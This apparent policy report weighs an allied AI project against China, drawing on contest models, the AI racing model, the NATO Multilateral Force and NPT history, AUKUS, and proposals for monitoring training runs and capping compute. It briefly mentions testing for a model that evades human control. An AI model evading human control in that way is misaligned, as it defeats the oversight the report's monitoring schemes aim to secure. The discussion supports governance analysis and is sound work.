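| Two blocs whose members split the prize | Each state | 25 |
| Two blocs, and a win protects every member in full | Each state | 50 |
| Two blocs, and a win protects every member in full | A joint project in each bloc, on behalf of both members | 100 |

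Under the formula, four separate states spend a total of 100 × 3/4, or 75. Two blocs that each act as one state spend a total of 100 × 1/2, or 50, because there are fewer rivals to outspend. If the members of each bloc would split the prize and they choose their spending separately, each member can win only 50, and total spending falls to 25.

Protection, unlike a prize that members split, can benefit every member in full. If an American AI model defended the whole alliance against cyber attacks, protecting Canada would not make Japan less safe. Each member therefore values a win at the full 100. Members that choose separately spend 50 in total, because each counts only its own benefit. A joint project counts the benefit to both members, so a win is worth 200 to each bloc and total spending rises to 100.

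Whether two blocs race harder than separate states therefore depends on the prize. Compared with four separate states, two joint projects spend less if they compete for something members must divide, such as a market, and more if they compete for security. But this comparison is less relevant to an allied AI project, because its likely members are already allies. For states already in blocs, deciding jointly instead of separately doubles spending, from 25 to 50 if members divide the prize and from 50 to 100 if a win protects them all.

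If partners share technology and this halves the cost of each unit of effort, the same money also buys twice the effort. Two blocs competing for a single prize would still spend 50 together, but they would get 100 units of effort for it, whereas the four separate states spent 75 and got 75 units. An alliance could therefore reduce spending on the race and still speed it up.

### Why allies hold back effort

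Alliance members that decide separately spend less because each one benefits from its partners' spending, which economists call free-riding. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this idea to argue that the largest members carry a disproportionate share of the cost, because they value defence most and will pay for much of it even if the others contribute little. The F-35 programme fits this pattern, since the United States paid a larger share of the development cost than its share of the planned aircraft.

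Allies hold back even more if they expect to compete with one another after winning. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) modelled three rivals, two of which may ally against the third and then fight each other for the prize, as with the Soviet Union and the United States in the Second World War. The model assumes that each extra unit of effort is harder to make than the last. Whatever the rivals' relative strengths, no two of them both wanted to ally, and the outsider always gained when the other two allied against it.

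By their formulas, three equally strong rivals competing for a prize worth 100 can each expect to gain about 22 if they all fight separately. If two of them ally, each ally's expected gain falls to about 15 and the outsider's rises to about 41. The allies try less hard because they would have to fight each other if they won, so their combined chance of winning drops from 67% to 46%.

Members of an AI project should therefore agree on how to divide the benefits before they start. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics found that alliances may form if members can share the prize without fighting each other over it, at least when the outsider is much weaker than the allies combined. Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock's *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (2009) offers another explanation, that limits on what each party can spend may make an alliance worthwhile.

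Technology sharing can also hold an alliance together. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) models a contest in which partners share technology, and their costs fall as the partnership grows. Its formulas give the same totals as the illustration for four separate states and for two blocs whose members split the prize. Those blocs are unstable because each member can expect to gain 18.75, but a member that leaves can expect 25 if the other bloc stays together. The remaining bloc stops spending because its members would each keep only half of the prize and cannot match states that would keep all of it. Dollinger finds that no alliance in this model is stable without shared technology.

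In a version of his model where free-riding is milder, Dollinger finds that the threat of losing access to shared technology is enough to keep everyone in the alliance. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026), the published article, reports the same result. F-35 partners face a similar threat, since they would lose parts and software updates if they left. But in Dollinger's result, the technology partnership and the alliance both include every contestant, so nobody is left to compete against. It therefore supports a global project more directly than one that excludes China.

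### One alliance against one rival

China has few partners that could help it build a frontier model, so a contest between two equal blocs represents the AI race poorly. A second original illustration therefore puts three allies against one rival. Each state again values a win at 100, and an allied win protects all three allies in full. When two sides value victory at *A* and *B*, the side that values it at *A* spends *A*² × *B*/(*A* + *B*)² and wins with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*).

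| Situation | Allies spend | Rival spends | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies decide separately | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Allies run a joint project | 56.25 | 18.75 | 25% |
| Allies run a joint project, and the rival's stake doubles to 200 | 72 | 48 | 40% |

The joint project raises total spending from 50 to 75, but the rival spends less than before because each unit of effort gains it less against a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for this effect in 2024, and it counts against Tegmark's claim that a Western race practically guarantees a Chinese one.

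Combining the allies' efforts may not discourage the rival if it also makes the rival much more afraid of losing. The rival's stake is the difference between winning and losing, so it grows if defeat by a united alliance looks worse than defeat by a loose one. If the stake rises from 100 to more than about 122, the rival spends more than it did before the allies combined. If it doubles, the rival's spending nearly doubles too, from 25 to 48. Katzke and Futerman argue that talk of lasting military superiority gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. In this model, such talk could cancel the discouragement that superiority is supposed to produce.

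### Safety in *Racing to the Precipice*

In these contests, racing costs only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the risk of disaster. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

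The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can afford only so much safety. Suppose it is ahead by *L*, chooses safety *s*, and faces enmity *e*. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is then its chance of a good outcome. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the second team. It will accept second place only if that is at least as good, which means:

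*s* ≤ *L*/*e*

This formula can support either side of the entente debate. A leader with an advantage of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.5. If forming a bloc doubles the advantage to 0.5 without changing enmity, the leader can choose full safety. If the bloc also doubles enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.5 despite the larger advantage.

Fewer teams make the race safer, because the best team is then usually further ahead of the next. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the average gap between the top two is one fifth of that range with four teams and one third with two. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, which weakens the case for openness as a way to calm a race.

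In this model, the alliance's effect on safety depends on how many teams it removes. A government laboratory that worked alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would add a team. An allied project would reduce the number only if it absorbed the companies' frontier work or limited what they could train, as MacAskill's draft treaty and the later phases of Belfield's plan would do.

### What the models leave out

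All these models assume that a state can increase its effort at will. Chinese developers cannot easily do so, because they are short of chips. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese companies call this shortage a main constraint. In the short run, a new allied project might therefore change China's spending on AI models very little, however threatening Beijing found it. China could instead respond by smuggling chips, stealing model weights, committing sabotage or expanding its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little evidence that this industry will catch up, although Beijing began investing heavily in it years before the American export controls.

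The models also assume that each side benefits only from its own effort. In practice, a company that distils an American AI model gains from American spending, so a bigger allied project could also speed up its rival, whether through distillation or theft. Extra allied spending would therefore buy a smaller lead than the formulas suggest, while still making more dangerous systems arrive sooner.

Finally, each contest has one prize and one moment of decision. Real governments can watch what the other side does, change course and negotiate. They also get much of their AI from companies that would build it without a military race, so an agreement between governments to end that race would not end the commercial one.

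## How have rivals responded when an alliance pooled its weapons?

The contest models assume that a rival responds to an alliance by changing how much it spends. When NATO planned a jointly crewed nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force (MLF), in the 1960s, the Soviet Union responded mainly by refusing to sign a treaty that the United States wanted. Disputes among the allies had stalled the fleet well before Washington gave up the plan in return for the treaty. China has objected loudly to AUKUS since 2021, but its protests are much easier to document than any change in its weapons programmes.

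### What the fleet offered West Germany

By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. American troops guarded the warheads and only the president could release them, though allied forces owned some of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans doubted that Washington would defend them if doing so put American cities at risk. Britain already had its own bomb and France tested one in 1960. American officials feared that West Germany would be the next to get one, although it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

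*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes the Multilateral Force (MLF) as an attempt to give the West Germans a greater voice in nuclear decisions while closing off the option of a German bomb. The United States first proposed it in December 1960, as five submarines carrying 80 Polaris missiles. In early 1963, President John F. Kennedy changed the plan to 25 surface ships with eight missiles each, or 200 in all. Sailors from several countries would serve together on every ship.

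West Germany would have owned part of the fleet, supplied some of its sailors and had a seat on the committee that controlled it, but it could not have fired the missiles on its own. Kennedy's guidelines required a unanimous vote of the committee, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted in April 1963 that firing would need American consent, according to *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004). Coded locks would also have prevented anyone from using the warheads without authorisation. The unanimity rule, like voting among the Eurofighter partners, would have given every member a veto. The West Germans worried that other Europeans could block the use of the weapons on German territory.

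The fleet would have added little to NATO's strength, since the United States would still have held 95% of the alliance's nuclear weapons. Dutch cabinet papers described in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* show that the foreign ministry listed six advantages, all of them political, such as tying the United States more closely to Europe. The defence minister called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", and worried that it would take money from conventional weapons.

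### The mixed crew of the *Claude V. Ricketts*

Washington tested a mixed crew on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, from June 1964 until the end of 1965. According to the magazine article *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* (2006), the US Navy supplied half the crew (ten officers and 164 sailors), and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The captain and his deputy were American, and everyone worked in English. No country was supposed to supply more than 40% of any department.

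Sailors slept alongside the people they worked with, not in national groups. On a typical watch, an Italian officer might run the bridge with a German at the helm. When a sailor broke the rules, the captain and the senior officer from that sailor's country dealt with it together.

The ship spent five months in the Mediterranean in 1965. Its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, returned "even more convinced" that mixed crews were militarily feasible, according to *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (The Press, 1965). The US Navy secretary, Paul Nitze, also declared the trial a success. It showed that sailors from seven countries could run a complicated warship together, but it did not test the harder problem of whether their governments could agree in a crisis on when to fire. Washington had already shelved the fleet by the time the ship came home.

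### Why Moscow objected

The Soviet Union objected mainly to West Germany's role. Its leaders thought serving on the ships would give West German sailors access to nuclear missiles and bring the country closer to an independent force. The American veto did not reassure them. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that West Germany would first try to replace the unanimity rule with majority voting, which would remove the veto.

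In private, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was more flexible. In October 1963 he told his allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that Moscow would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty stopped West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany asked Moscow to at least keep up its public opposition, for propaganda. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Americans that Moscow would sign a treaty if they dropped the fleet.

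The Soviet position hardened after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. That December, Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard the creation of the fleet "in whatever form", with West German access to nuclear weapons, as a hostile act.

The American and Soviet governments both wanted what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand them over and other states would promise not to acquire them. A dispute over what counted as handing them over stalled the talks for almost three years, according to Selezneva's chapter *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, published by Russia's PIR Center. The dispute may have delayed other agreements too. Lawrence Weiler, an American negotiator, told Kimball and Atlas (2017, *Lawrence Weiler*) that the Soviets would not discuss limits on long-range nuclear weapons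 until Germany's nuclear future was settled. The two governments announced talks on those weapons on the day they signed the NPT.

The Soviet response was diplomatic. Alberque's history records threats, protests and a withheld treaty, but no Soviet weapons programme that the MLF set off. Since the fleet never sailed, Moscow never had to decide on a military response.

### How Washington gave up the fleet and kept the rest

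The argument over the treaty centred on a few words in Articles I and II, which set out what nuclear and non-nuclear states are forbidden to do. The table compares three versions of Article I. The "existing arrangements" are American warheads stored in Europe, allied crews trained to deliver them, and joint planning.

| Version | What it would ban | A jointly owned nuclear fleet | Existing arrangements |
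|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Transfer into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, including through an alliance | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Any right for non-nuclear states to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons | Banned | Banned, on a strict reading |
| Final text, 1968 | Transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" | Banned | Allowed, on the American reading |

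In October 1965 Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the US National Security Council, feared that the Soviet draft would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, but thought that Moscow might drop that language if Washington gave up the fleet. In April 1966 President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to develop proposals for allied participation in nuclear planning that excluded jointly crewed forces.

Rusk and Gromyko agreed in New York that September to draft the two articles jointly. Three American and three Soviet diplomats worked on them for about a week. The Soviets gave up wording against "participation" in nuclear arrangements and proposed bans on training allied troops and placing weapons on allied soil. In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transferring weapons through a group of states. In October, Rusk decided to give the new wording to Moscow before showing it to the West Germans,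 because he saw no point in upsetting allies until he knew the Soviets were serious.

The arrangements NATO kept depended on a narrow reading of the treaty. The American government argued that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carried them, so an ally could own the aircraft and train its crews. The warheads could stay on allied territory because Americans controlled them. If the president released them to allies in a war, the treaty would no longer apply.

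In April 1967 the Americans gave Moscow a written summary of this reading. Alberque reports that the Soviets accepted it without comment and did not challenge it during the rest of the negotiations. Selezneva says they replied that one-sided interpretations would not bind them, and describes the result as "an agreement to disagree". Alberque was a NATO official when he wrote and was answering a Russian accusation, so each account suits its author's side. Both agree that the treaty depended on the compromise between Washington and Moscow. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and Moscow's criticism stayed muted until after the Cold War. Since 2014 Russia has said openly that NATO's nuclear sharing breaks the treaty.

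### A seat in the planning group

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, with a permanent seat for West Germany. The group grew out of a mid-1965 proposal by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It provided for consultation, planning and training, which officials called "software", rather than shared weapons, which they called "hardware".

An earlier working group shows what that meant in practice. American, British, West German, Italian and Turkish representatives met in Washington in February 1966 and discussed the Soviet nuclear threat, NATO's forces and plans, and how a nuclear war might turn out. Later they worked on targets and the tasks of NATO's nuclear forces. Members of the new group therefore learned how the United States might use nuclear weapons in Europe and could try to influence the plans. They did not own any warheads or vote on whether to fire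 them.

Nuti (2021), in *NATO's Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, writes that the negotiators defined the group's work so that the treaty would allow it, and worded the treaty so that Moscow could not challenge the group.

### Did Moscow stop the fleet, or did the allies?

The 1966 bargain partly supports the view that shared hardware alarmed the rival, while consultation satisfied the ally without alarming anyone. Moscow had tolerated thousands of American warheads in Europe but would not sign a treaty that allowed 200 jointly owned missiles. It was more concerned about who would control the weapons than about how many there were.

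But the Soviets objected to consultation too. They protested against McNamara's proposal as soon as NATO announced it. In January 1966 a Soviet diplomat said that even letting West Germany take part in planning would amount to giving it access to nuclear weapons. Gromyko dropped the demand for a ban on consultation only when he was about to get a ban on the fleet. American officials had wondered all along whether the Soviet complaints were sincere or meant to divide NATO. Moscow's acceptance of the planning group shows that it minded consultation less than shared weapons, though it may still have considered consultation harmful.

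The timing is a bigger problem for this reading, because disagreements within NATO had stalled the fleet almost two years before the bargain. France at first tolerated West German participation, but in late October 1964, when an agreement seemed close, it threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market, the forerunner of the EU. It was also pressing Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, Adenauer's successor, to accept by 15 December a common European grain price that would hurt German farmers, and the two disputes merged into one crisis.

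Britain thought that the fleet would be costly and would make West Germany more interested in nuclear weapons. It proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which included British bombers and submarines as well as some mixed-crew ships. The proposal delayed a decision for more than a year. In December 1964 Johnson dropped the deadline for an agreement and told officials to stop pressing the allies. Kustnetsov attributes Johnson's decision to damage to Franco-German relations, French opposition, British reluctance and the mixed feelings of other allies.

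Congress would have been another obstacle. American law prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons, and the congressional committee on atomic energy was unlikely to approve an amendment. Some of its members had inspected American nuclear sites in Europe in 1960 and were shocked by how the weapons were kept. The Defense Department replied that complete control was possible only on American territory. A 1966 Senate debate on a resolution supporting non-proliferation showed that senators would not allow the transfer of American weapons to a NATO fleet. Many Pentagon officials also thought the fleet was unnecessary.

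Political changes in West Germany explain less. When Erhard replaced Adenauer in October 1963, support for the fleet grew, because he was keener to work with Washington and less interested in a French offer of nuclear cooperation. His government began to give way in the summer of 1966. In early July his defence minister hinted to an American official that West Germany might give up on shared weapons, though three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that the option had to stay open. By late September he told Johnson that nobody expected shared weapons any longer, as long as Germans knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy. Kurt Georg Kiesinger replaced him as chancellor that December, after the Americans and Soviets had drafted the treaty's main articles, so the change of government cannot explain why Washington gave way.

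Consultation did not fully satisfy the allies either. Nuti finds that some saw it as a poor substitute for sharing the weapons and accepted the planning group only when it was clear that they would get nothing else. The West German and Italian governments regarded the new treaty text as almost a betrayal, because Washington had negotiated it with the Soviet Union, the state NATO existed to deter. Their later consent shows that they found the arrangement tolerable, but not that it met their original aims. They won some changes, including a review after 25 years instead of an indefinite treaty, and protection for European nuclear inspections.

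Some historians argue that NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the American nuclear guarantee and the Non-Proliferation Treaty together kept Western European states from building their own nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the treaty and never built a bomb. Since all three came at about the same time, it is hard to say how much its seat in the planning group contributed.

Opposition within the alliance best explains why NATO did not build the fleet. The Soviet objection better explains why the United States then accepted a treaty that ruled out jointly owned warheads, when it could have shelved the idea without ruling it out. The planning group made that restriction easier for West Germany to accept.

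### China's protests against AUKUS

Within a day of the AUKUS announcement in September 2021, China's foreign ministry said the pact would damage regional stability, intensify an arms race and undermine non-proliferation. AUKUS is best known for the nuclear-powered submarines planned for Australia, not for the technology-sharing under Pillar II. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will run on highly enriched uranium, which a state could use to make a bomb.

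China then argued at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, that supplying this fuel to a country without nuclear weapons would violate the purpose of the NPT. In September 2022 China proposed a resolution against AUKUS at the agency's annual conference, but withdrew it when it could not win enough support. The AUKUS governments answered that the treaty permits nuclear propulsion and that Australia would not acquire nuclear weapons. As in the 1960s, a rival argued that an alliance was using a gap in the rules to give a member sensitive nuclear technology.

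These protests show that Beijing disliked AUKUS and was willing to put diplomatic effort into opposing it, but not that it built anything sooner as a result. China's application on 16 September 2021 to join the Trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) looked like a reply to AUKUS, but President Xi Jinping had said in November 2020 that China would consider joining.

China's military programmes raise the same difficulty. Researchers published satellite images of large new Chinese missile silo fields in June and July 2021, before AUKUS was announced, and China was expanding its navy and building nuclear submarines well before then. AUKUS cannot have started these programmes, although it could have affected their pace later.

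To show that AUKUS sped up a Chinese weapons programme, a researcher would need evidence that China brought forward a date, increased a budget or placed a larger order after September 2021. The researcher would also need a reason to attribute the change to AUKUS and not to American forces in the Pacific, the dispute over Taiwan or earlier plans. None of the events described here meets that test. Chinese officials' statements are a poor substitute for such evidence, because officials may have private reasons to exaggerate or play down their concern.

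### What the two cases suggest about AI

The MLF suggests that a rival may care a great deal about which ally gets control. Moscow's fear of West Germany came from a war that had ended less than twenty years earlier. The closest equivalent is China's memory of Japanese invasion, and Japan would be a founder of the AI project that MacAskill proposes. Beijing might object more strongly to Japan holding model weights than to Canada holding them, even if both had agreed to the same rules.

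Dobrynin assumed that members could later change unanimity to majority voting, which suggests that a rival will not trust a voting rule to stay in place. A Chinese official reading the charter of an allied AI project could likewise worry that members might later change any rule against using the model to attack.

An alliance could promise to keep its model weights in the United States and give members only hosted access. This would resemble American custody of warheads, but a rival would find it much harder to confirm. Warheads are physical objects that a state can guard, lock and count, and Soviet diplomats thought each side's intelligence services could detect a violation of the NPT without special inspections. A copy of model weights can move between computers without leaving anything for a satellite to photograph.

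A shared AI project could also change the military balance much more than the MLF would have. The fleet would have changed who controlled a small part of an arsenal that the Soviets already faced, whereas an AI project would aim to build more capable models than its members could build separately. A rival might then fear the total capability as well as the member holding it, and the MLF's history is a poor guide to how strongly it would react. Neither the MLF nor AUKUS shows how a rival responds once a shared weapon is working, because NATO cancelled the fleet and Australia has not yet received its submarines.

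Allies might also start from a weaker position on AI than West Germany did on nuclear weapons. When West Germany settled for consultation, American warheads were already on its territory and its own forces were training to deliver them, so the planning group gave it influence over a defence it already had. An ally that joined a similar group on AI would learn how Washington planned to use its models, but might still have no model for its own armed forces. After losing access to the best American models for 18 days in 2026, it would have good reason to ask for more than consultation.

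## What terms could reassure the rival bloc?

In 1966 the United States eased Soviet fears by giving up the proposed jointly owned nuclear fleet. Belfield and MacAskill hope to reassure China without giving up the AI project. Belfield would make the project easier for a rival to monitor, and MacAskill would give outsiders a share of the benefits. Both plans are harder to apply to a project that openly serves its members' defence.

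### Belfield's argument

Belfield considers a rival that expects to lose the race to advanced AI. It can accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten its opponent with anything from sanctions and cyber attacks to blockades and military strikes. He wants to make an agreement more attractive to the rival than making threats.

The rival bloc may fear that one national leader will secretly decide to use advanced AI in a surprise attack. Belfield thinks it would fear this less from a joint project, because the leader would have to persuade allied governments and companies to go along, and could hardly do that in secret.

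A joint project would also produce records. A national project could hide the start of a large training run, but a joint one would have to tell its members when the run would happen, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. It would assess the risks before training and test the model before deployment. Belfield suggests showing a rival some of these records, with the sensitive parts removed.

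Later, the project could become the main site for inspections like those under START, the 1991 treaty on Soviet and American long-range nuclear weapons. Members would pay for a bigger cluster at each stage, and Belfield thinks that as their shared investment grew, it would become less likely that one of them was hiding a project of similar size. An auditor could do some of the monitoring remotely by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

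Belfield prefers a single site partly because it is easier to monitor than a cluster spread over several countries. MacAskill would put half the computing power outside the United States to protect the other members from an American takeover. An arrangement that gives allies more control over the United States could therefore make the project harder for China to inspect.

### Which records could a defence project show?

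Belfield thinks the project could share redacted test results "without conceding any advantage". Doing so is easier with a civilian model than with one that armed forces rely on. The table shows what each record would probably reveal if the project were openly used for military purposes.

| Record | What a rival would learn | What the members would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date, length and computing of a training run | How big the next model is and when to expect it | Helping the rival to time theft or sabotage |
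| Training data | Whether the model has learned from military material | Exposing intelligence sources and military priorities |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Whether the model can, for example, break into networks | Showing how strong it is and which defences stop it |
| Later adaptation by armed forces | Whether members have turned it into a weapon | Exposing plans and targets |

The most reassuring records are the ones that members would least want to release. If the project removed everything about cyber attack from its test results, China would learn nothing about the ability it feared most. But China might learn from the full results that its own networks were more exposed than it had thought, and be less reassured than before.

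The project could release the size and date of a training run more safely than other details, but the rival bloc would learn little from them about the run's purpose. A defence ministry could adapt the finished model on its own classified data, using far less computing power than the original run, so inspectors watching for large runs would probably miss the most military part of the work. Members could more freely share tests for dangers that neither side wants, such as a model that evades human control or helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

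### Could Washington run a second project in secret?

Belfield expected a training run in 2030 to need a data centre drawing about 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and nobody could build one unnoticed. But a rival would also need to know what existing data centres were computing, and American companies already own very large ones. Until Belfield's partnership had absorbed those companies' frontier work, inspectors at the joint site would miss most of the American AI industry.

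A secret military version would not need its own frontier training run either, because American agencies could adapt a copy of the joint model. The allies might not know about this version, since under Belfield's plan American agencies would guard the clusters and the United States would have the greatest access to the models. Monitoring would have to cover company data centres as well as the joint site, and Washington would presumably demand the same access in China.

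### Would Beijing trust the partners to restrain Washington?

Belfield's point about surprise attacks requires only that allies would learn of a plan in time to object or leak it. This is plausible for a major war, which takes months of visible preparation, but much less so for a cyber attack, which American forces with their own copy of the model could launch without telling anyone. Allies that did find out could object but not veto the attack, because Washington would have the final say under Belfield's plan.

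The partners in MacAskill's proposal would have more power because they would have access to the shutdown switches. China might also value this protection against the United States. But the switches would not affect copies of the model that armed forces ran on their own computers, and a defence project would have more such copies than a civilian one. All the founders are also friends of the United States. Soviet diplomats doubted that a voting rule in NATO's nuclear fleet would last, and Chinese diplomats could doubt that Canada or Japan would switch off an American model during a crisis with China.

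Adding partners could even increase Beijing's fears. If the project includes Japan, China has to worry about another government whose disputes might draw the United States into a conflict.

### What MacAskill offers to countries outside

MacAskill's note for Forethought relies less on trust and more on rewards for outsiders "in good standing", meaning countries that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The draft caps unapproved training at 10²⁷ computing operations, a limit the project could change as AI improves. A country's compliance would have to be verifiable.

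In return, these countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet, and could trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable. These countries would also share the 10% of equity reserved for them, half of it equally and half by population. Members would cut off all other outsiders from AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain enough that they have less reason to steal the weights, race ahead or threaten the project.

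China has about 17% of the world's population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of the equity, roughly half of what the average smaller founder would hold. Its share would rise if fewer countries qualified.

China could also join as a non-founding member and buy more shares. But the founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two thirds needed for a major decision. Even if China and other newcomers bought every share on offer, they could not block a decision the founders all supported. Major decisions include whether an outsider is still in good standing, so China's rivals would control the vote in a dispute over its conduct.

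### Why Taiwan is not a founder

MacAskill leaves Taiwan off his list of founders to make China more likely to take part, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and so has as strong a claim as the chip-supplying countries he includes. He would invite it to join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it already uses in some international bodies. Belfield, who expects no Chinese participation, includes Taiwan from the start.

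Leaving Taiwan out would remove an obvious reason for Beijing to refuse, but it would also leave the project without a formal tie to its most important supplier. Nor would it settle the hardest question for a defence project, which is whether the members could use the model to help defend Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so it could treat any such use as a breach of the promise on sovereignty. The members could reply that they had promised to respect China's sovereignty without accepting its claim to Taiwan. Unless the two sides agreed in advance what the promise covered, it could fail during a crisis over Taiwan, when it would be needed most.

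Taiwan remains a prominent issue between the United States and China. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), Xi Jinping asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

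### What China would gain and lose

The most valuable term for China would be secure access to computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Washington is now trying to close both routes, so exclusion from AI trade would hurt China.

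MacAskill's draft gives members, but not outsiders in good standing, the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or better. China can already buy the H200, a newer chip than the H100, under American licences. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

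In exchange, China would give up its independent route to frontier AI. It could still train smaller models, including narrow military ones, but it would depend on a service that its rivals ran and could withdraw for the most capable systems. European allies found that kind of dependence hard to accept after 18 days without the best American models, and China would have less reason to trust the host than they did. If the project also served its members' defence, China would give up frontier training while its rivals used theirs to prepare for a conflict with it.

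China would therefore find the offer most appealing if it had fallen far behind and expected to fall further. While its models are only months behind the American ones, about 0.9% of the equity and revocable access are too little in return for leaving the race. If the gap became very large, China might accept, but Washington would have less reason to offer anything.

### Promised limits or equal limits?

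An allied project could instead limit its own military uses. Members might promise never to use the model in nuclear launch decisions or in attacks on hospitals and power grids. They could do this at once, without China's consent, and the promises might also reassure their own voters. But the promises would restrain only one side, members could drop them in a crisis, and China could not easily check whether members were keeping them.

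Under equal limits, each side gives something up and gets something in return. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement in which China and the NATO countries accept the same ceiling on the computing that anyone may use to train a model. AI would still improve, because developers could find better data and methods. An allied project could continue and serve its members' armed forces, because the ceiling would limit the size of models, not their use.

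A common ceiling would require the United States and its allies to give up more than China, however, because they have far more advanced chips. That makes it more attractive to Beijing than a promise about uses, but less attractive to anyone who expects a long allied lead to bring safety. It also answers part of Tegmark's objection to a Western race, since each government could hold back knowing that the other had accepted the same ceiling.

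Finke's choice of signatories would leave out Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, which are founders in MacAskill's plan but do not belong to NATO. If the ceiling did not bind them, the allies could move a larger training run to Japan. China would therefore want the ceiling to cover every country in the project.

### When would the limits end?

Neither side is likely to accept a ceiling without knowing how it could be raised. Finke rates several conditions for raising it on accuracy (whether the condition reflects a real fall in risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it) and sovereignty (whether states keep a way out). The table gives some of his ratings, which are his own judgements.

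| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

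Each way of deciding when to lift the limits has an obvious weakness. Developers could spend the years before a fixed date preparing to race again, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. If lifting them required a particular state to join a global project, that state could keep them in force by refusing. An alliance project that excluded China would not meet that requirement. MacAskill's project could move towards meeting it by admitting China, but Belfield's would stay closed to rivals.

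Finke recommends limits for five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. The conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.

A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice would give signatories time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. START required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, required two years. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North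 Korea invoked one in 2003 when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments still do not recognise that withdrawal.

The four-month notice period protects the signatories better against an outsider than against each other. One of them could buy chips, prepare data and design a larger model while staying under the ceiling, then give notice and start training as soon as the period ended. The other would need to monitor chip stocks as well as training runs to see this coming. Finke also assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's data centres, so a state that cheated would mainly lose its reputation.

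### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

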